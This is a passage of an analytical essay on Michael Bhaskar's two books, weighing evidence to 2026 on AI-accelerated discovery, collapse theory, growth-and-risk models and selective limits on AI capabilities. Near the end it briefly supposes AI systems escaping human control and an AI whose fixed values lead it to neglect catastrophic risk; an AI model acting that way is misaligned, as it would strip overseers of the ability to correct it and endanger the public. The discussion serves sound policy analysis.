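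In practice the two are harder to separate. One of Bhaskar's examples of lost boldness is the early liver transplants, in which the patients risked far more than the surgeons. The patients were gravely ill and had reasons to accept the danger, but a regulator who stopped such a trial would be doing roughly what *The Coming Wave* recommends, stepping in when a new technology starts hurting people.

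Audits could also make AI companies less inventive without making their systems safer. In his summary of *Human Frontiers*, Bhaskar complained of a "bureaucratic, safety-first, often intensely regulated atmosphere" across institutions. He told Hear This Idea that when somebody constantly measures everything, people optimise for the measure and ideas suffer. A safety audit is also a measure, so if he is right that this happens in universities, AI companies will learn to pass audits, which may be easier than making their systems safe, and will avoid unusual designs that might puzzle an auditor.

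The natural compromise, regulating a few dangerous kinds of work strictly and leaving everyone else alone, works much less well for AI than for a field like synthetic DNA. Governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders without affecting mathematicians or composers. But AI is what Suleyman and Bhaskar call omni-use. A model that can be used to search 3 million scientific papers and find new materials may also be able to find new weapons. The conflict is therefore worst for the tool in which Bhaskar had placed most of his hopes. A licence strict enough to contain AI would delay some of the discoveries he was looking forward to, and he would have to decide how long a delay to accept.

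### Three readings of the two books

The simplest explanation is that Bhaskar changed his mind. In 2021 he disliked safety-first institutions, found the approaching Great Acceleration "incredibly exciting" and hardly discussed its dangers, but two years later he was warning of catastrophe. He had good reason to think again, because AI was improving quickly. Suleyman recalls that while he and Bhaskar were writing, new models and products came out every week and sometimes every day.

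Bhaskar defended big ideas and announced his governance project in the same interview, so he held both views at once. Traces of the second appear even earlier, in the Spectator essay, where he thought it "perhaps for the best" that Kahn and Wiener's forecast of mining with nuclear explosions had not come true. He also expected new ideas in law and philosophy to come from "grappling with the radical implications of powerful, widely dispersed technology". He does not seem to have given up the first view since. The Global Speakers Bureau's *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, an undated profile that must postdate *The Coming Wave* because it lists the book, still offers a talk on "Where Big Ideas Come from and How We Can Have More", although agencies don't always update such lists.

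The books can also be read as a sequence. *Human Frontiers* predicted that AI and synthetic biology would end the Great Stagnation, and *The Coming Wave* is about what to do when these technologies arrive. On this reading, the shortage of ideas and the lack of control belong to successive periods, so the same person can worry about both. Bhaskar came close to saying this in 2022, when he thought that "a real acceleration, like right now" might be under way and that the big ideas it produced would call for other big ideas to manage them.

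This explains more of what Bhaskar said than a simple change of mind does, but it doesn't fit the timing well. He had expected the revival within 20 or 30 years. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman predicts that AI will match people at a great variety of tasks within about three years. To move from the first forecast to the second, Bhaskar would have had to change his mind about the facts, even if his values stayed the same. A reader of *Human Frontiers* alone would not have guessed that the revival would need to be contained.

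Alternatively, the caution may be mostly Suleyman's, since he had argued for it for years before the book. The interview is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because if the governance project was already their joint book, Bhaskar's interest in the subject may have come from Suleyman. Bhaskar did say that he had worried about dangerous ideas before, but he said it after the new project had begun. The parts of *The Coming Wave* that are easiest to trace to him, the claim about collapse and probably the "meta-problem", are about why the world needs progress, while the case for control is harder to attribute to him.

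Since the book's publication, Bhaskar's statements without Suleyman have varied in how cautious they are. In the December 2023 Schroders podcast, he was milder than the book. In August 2026, he told Walter Scott that he wanted to be sure superintelligence would improve human lives before anyone built it. That is a far more demanding standard than he applied in 2022, when he was content that big ideas were welcome on balance.

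By then, however, Suleyman was running Microsoft AI, where Bhaskar worked. The speakers' bureau describes Bhaskar's job there as strategy and communications, and his team's work as "scenario planning, horizon scanning and thought leadership". Part of his job is to explain the effects of AI on his employer's behalf, so it is hard to know how much of his recent caution he would have arrived at on his own.

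## Whether the evidence supports the combined view

Whichever author supplied which part, the two books together support the view that AI will revive discovery, that stopping development is more dangerous than continuing it, and that societies can limit the dangers without losing the discoveries. Nobody could test much of this when *The Coming Wave* came out in 2023. As of December 2026, there is plenty of evidence about discovery and some about limits, but the claim about stopping still rests on history and economic theory.

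### AI and the revival of discovery

Mathematics has changed most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how regularly prime numbers occur. To measure the wider change, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. His *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The blog Techno | Phil | oSoph, in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), quotes his figures for the top 300, of which 95 were resolved in 2026, seven of them by people working without AI.

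Counting mentions measures how famous a problem is, and AI companies most want to solve famous problems, so the ranking may exaggerate how much of mathematics AI has solved. An October release by OpenAI gives a better idea of the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63 per cent of those and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI then withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried, though specialists had been stuck on them.

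The cost matters more for Bhaskar's thesis. Bloom and colleagues had shown that each step of progress was taking more and more researchers. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each OpenAI result cost $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much, the total would be about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, or at most a month or two of a mathematician's salary. In this one field, then, ideas have become easier to find, although the estimate leaves out the enormous expense of building the model, and some of the best results took much more computing.

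Are these AI results big ideas? Most are more than lucky counterexamples, which made up only a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One of OpenAI's October papers showed that the zeros relevant to the Riemann hypothesis all lie within a narrower strip than anyone had previously proved. The paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is how Bhaskar thinks most big ideas start.

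But Bhaskar also requires purchase, or wide uptake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them, sometimes for practical purposes. Nobody has yet had time to absorb the ideas in the 372 papers.

The supply of good questions may also run short. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that people were mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent a pointless problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but Tao (2026) compares this abundance to the sea around a country that is running out of drinking water. Bhaskar used Charles Jones's image of a fishing lake to explain stagnation, and AI, as a much better rod, could empty that lake sooner. To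 replenish the supply of good problems, AI would have to pose them as well as solve them, and so far it has mostly answered questions that people had already asked.

Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for changes in the pace of discovery in public records. By August it had found a sharp acceleration in reports of software flaws and a probable one in mathematics, but no clear change in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish or the speed of training a small language model. METR calls this a puzzle, given how often AI laboratories announce such improvements, and suspects that some laboratories keep their gains secret.

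Laboratory science has produced promising single cases. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature Medicine* on rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI systems at Insilico Medicine helped find both the target and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose in the best-performing group and fell in the placebo group, but the trial had only 71 patients. In November 2026 OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with some help from specialised models. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, put the success rate at about 11 per cent.

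A broader study, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials when they used AI. This seemed to show what Bhaskar had predicted, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. No study of comparable scope has replaced the paper.

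Productivity also lags behind activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). A computer can check many proofs in hours, whereas a drug needs years of trials and a program needs people who want it. AI has sped up the parts of research where results can be checked quickly, and the remaining steps now limit how fast it advances.

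Settling the question requires counting the AI-derived medicines, materials and methods in ordinary use and comparing the total with the cost of research. Bhaskar allowed 20 or 30 years for the revival, so weak results in 2026 don't refute him. Ten more years of spectacular proofs with no more new medicines than before would count heavily against him.

### Whether stagnant societies collapse

*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, is the obvious place to look for support for Bhaskar's claim about collapse. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of social and political complexity. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and public works. They use the cheapest solutions first, so each addition costs more and achieves less. Eventually people gain so little from the whole structure that a shock can bring it down.

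Tainter's theory only partly fits Bhaskar's. The societies that collapse in Tainter's account keep solving problems but with diminishing returns, which resembles what Bloom and colleagues found. In 2010 Tainter, with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, reported that American inventors were producing fewer patents each. But new technology is only one way for a society to avoid collapse. Tainter has also written about the Byzantine Empire, which lost much of its territory in the seventh century, simplified its army and administration, and survived until 1453.

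Other scholars doubt that "collapse" is the right word for many of the famous cases. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a collection edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, is aimed mainly at the popular writer Jared Diamond, but its objection also applies to Bhaskar. Maya kings lost power and their cities emptied, yet millions of Maya people live in Mexico and Central America today. If the end of a government counts as a collapse, almost every old society has collapsed, whether or not it was inventive.

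Case selection is an even bigger problem. By modern standards, nearly every society before about 1800 was technologically stagnant, including ancient Egypt, which lasted some 3,000 years with interruptions. Studying only the societies that fell will therefore nearly always turn up stagnation, whether or not it caused the fall. A fair test would rate all societies for inventiveness before looking at what happened to them. *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), does part of this for 324 premodern states. It reports that the risk of a state ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off, but it measures the states' age, not their inventiveness. There is also no good comparison group, because sustained rapid innovation has happened only once, in the industrial world, and is only about 250 years old.

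The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that falling behind is dangerous when rivals keep advancing. Tokugawa Japan restricted foreign contact and stayed mostly at peace for over two centuries, until American warships that it could not match arrived in 1853. The shogunate fell 15 years later. This is a good argument against one country giving up AI alone, but it provides little evidence about a ban that everyone obeyed, which is the case on which the dilemma in *The Coming Wave* depends.

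### A model of growth and risk

There is a better argument against stopping, and it doesn't need collapsing empires. It comes from the paper that one of Bhaskar's interviewers cited to him in 2022. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treats the chance of an existential catastrophe as something that consumption increases and safety spending reduces:

yearly risk = constant × consumption^ε × safety^−β

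The exponents ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. If ε is larger than β and society always spends the same share on safety, risk grows without limit. But as people get richer, they gain less from having more and care more about living to enjoy it, so they should put a larger share of their resources into safety. Risk can then rise and later fall, with a "time of perils" in the middle.

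If ε is much larger than β and research yields rapidly diminishing returns, no amount of spending can prevent catastrophe. This should concern readers of *Human Frontiers*, which relies on evidence of diminishing returns.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with a simpler model in which risk depends only on the level of technology. The chance of survival depends on cumulative risk, the total of all the yearly risks:

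chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

A world that stops developing stays at its current level of risk forever, so given unlimited time it is certain to meet a catastrophe. A world that keeps going might reach safety. Invented numbers show how much depends on the details:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 37% |
| 0.5% for a century, then 0.01% | 55% |
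| 1.5% for a century, then 0.01% | 20% |
| 0.5% for a century, then 0.1% | 25% |
| 1.5% for 50 years, then 0.01% | 43% |
| 3% for 50 years, then 0.01% | 20% |

If stopping means a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a moderately dangerous century is worth going through but a very dangerous one isn't, with the break-even point at about 0.9 per cent. Even the moderately dangerous century isn't worth it if the risk afterwards falls only to 0.1 per cent. If the world could stop at 0.01 per cent, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the millennium, so even if doom is certain, as in the theory, it could be a very long way off.

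The last two rows show the effect of speed. Getting through the worst period in half the time raises the chance of survival from 20 to 43 per cent if the yearly risk stays the same. If going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the benefit disappears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "transition risk" for the danger that comes from developing new technology rather than from having it.

Their December 2025 version concludes that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this as a case against slowing down. But it also quotes the paper's caveat that if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed of experiments, faster growth increases transition risk, and there may be a safest speed.

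Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simple model also assumes that everything speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which safety policies improve on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates. Cumulative risk then goes from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Bhaskar's contrast between stalled politics and fast digital technology implies much the same mismatch.

The remaining objections are mostly about who decides. The philosopher David Thorstad replied to Aschenbrenner that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks, according to Riley Harris's 2023 summary of Thorstad's work. The 2024 version answers this by making risk rise directly with technology, but it still relies on a planner who sensibly spends more on safety as society gets richer. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper,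 pointed out that governments afraid of being conquered will pay for dangerous weapons however rich they are. This comment raises, in economic terms, Bhaskar's question about who "we" are.

AI could also remove the human planner. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an economy run by AI. If the AI's values became fixed before it recognised that growth was adding to the risk, it might do too little about that risk. In some of their scenarios, people would prefer not to develop such AI.

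No experiment can settle whether the yearly risk of catastrophe will eventually fall. It is easier to check the proposed cause, which is that societies spend a rising share of their income on prevention as they get richer. If AI makes countries much richer and that share stays flat, the case for continuing to develop technology loses its main support.

### Limiting the dangers without losing the discoveries

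Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. It is less clear that anyone can separate helpful from dangerous capabilities in AI, because they overlap so much.

METR found its sharpest acceleration in software flaws. Maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of those. Attackers don't seem to have kept pace. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that reported flaws rose 45 per cent in the first half of 2026, while those known to have been exploited rose 10 per cent. This is encouraging but early evidence, because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

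Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the hacking ability presumably came from general skill with software, as the idea of omni-use in *The Coming Wave* would suggest.

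The restriction doesn't seem to have removed much useful ability either. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reported that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with downloadable weights on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which tests models. But anyone who downloads it may be able to train the missing material back in. A proper test would compare versions with and without that material on both hacking and scientific work, then measure how cheaply outsiders could restore what Moonshot had removed.

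Anthropic and OpenAI restricted knowledge rather than a model's skills. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, they said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief (2026) pointed out that the National Security Agency had been less reassuring three days before the statement, when it issued a notice describing "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

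The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two of the companies report finding weaknesses independently, which strengthens her case. Such secrecy probably gains months or a few years. That may be enough here, because replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. An engineered pathogen would be much harder to deal with on that timetable, because nobody can replace people's immune systems.

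The best evidence for selective limits comes from a field where defenders can repair the flaws they find. It also shows that limits may bring only a short delay in other fields. The case for selective limits would be much stronger if a restriction in biology held for years while useful research continued.

Suleyman has proposed a different division, between kinds of AI. In November 2025 he announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", AI that surpasses people at particular tasks, such as medical diagnosis, and stays within limits that people set. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control. Suleyman took these positions as head of Microsoft AI, and Bhaskar, who works there, may not share them.

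The discoveries of 2026 make this plan look harder. General-purpose models produced OpenAI's mathematical results and designed its proteins, so a company that keeps its AI narrow may give up some of the benefits Suleyman wants. His pledge also binds only Microsoft. If he was right in 2023 that others would go ahead without him, a competitor could still build the system Microsoft had abandoned.
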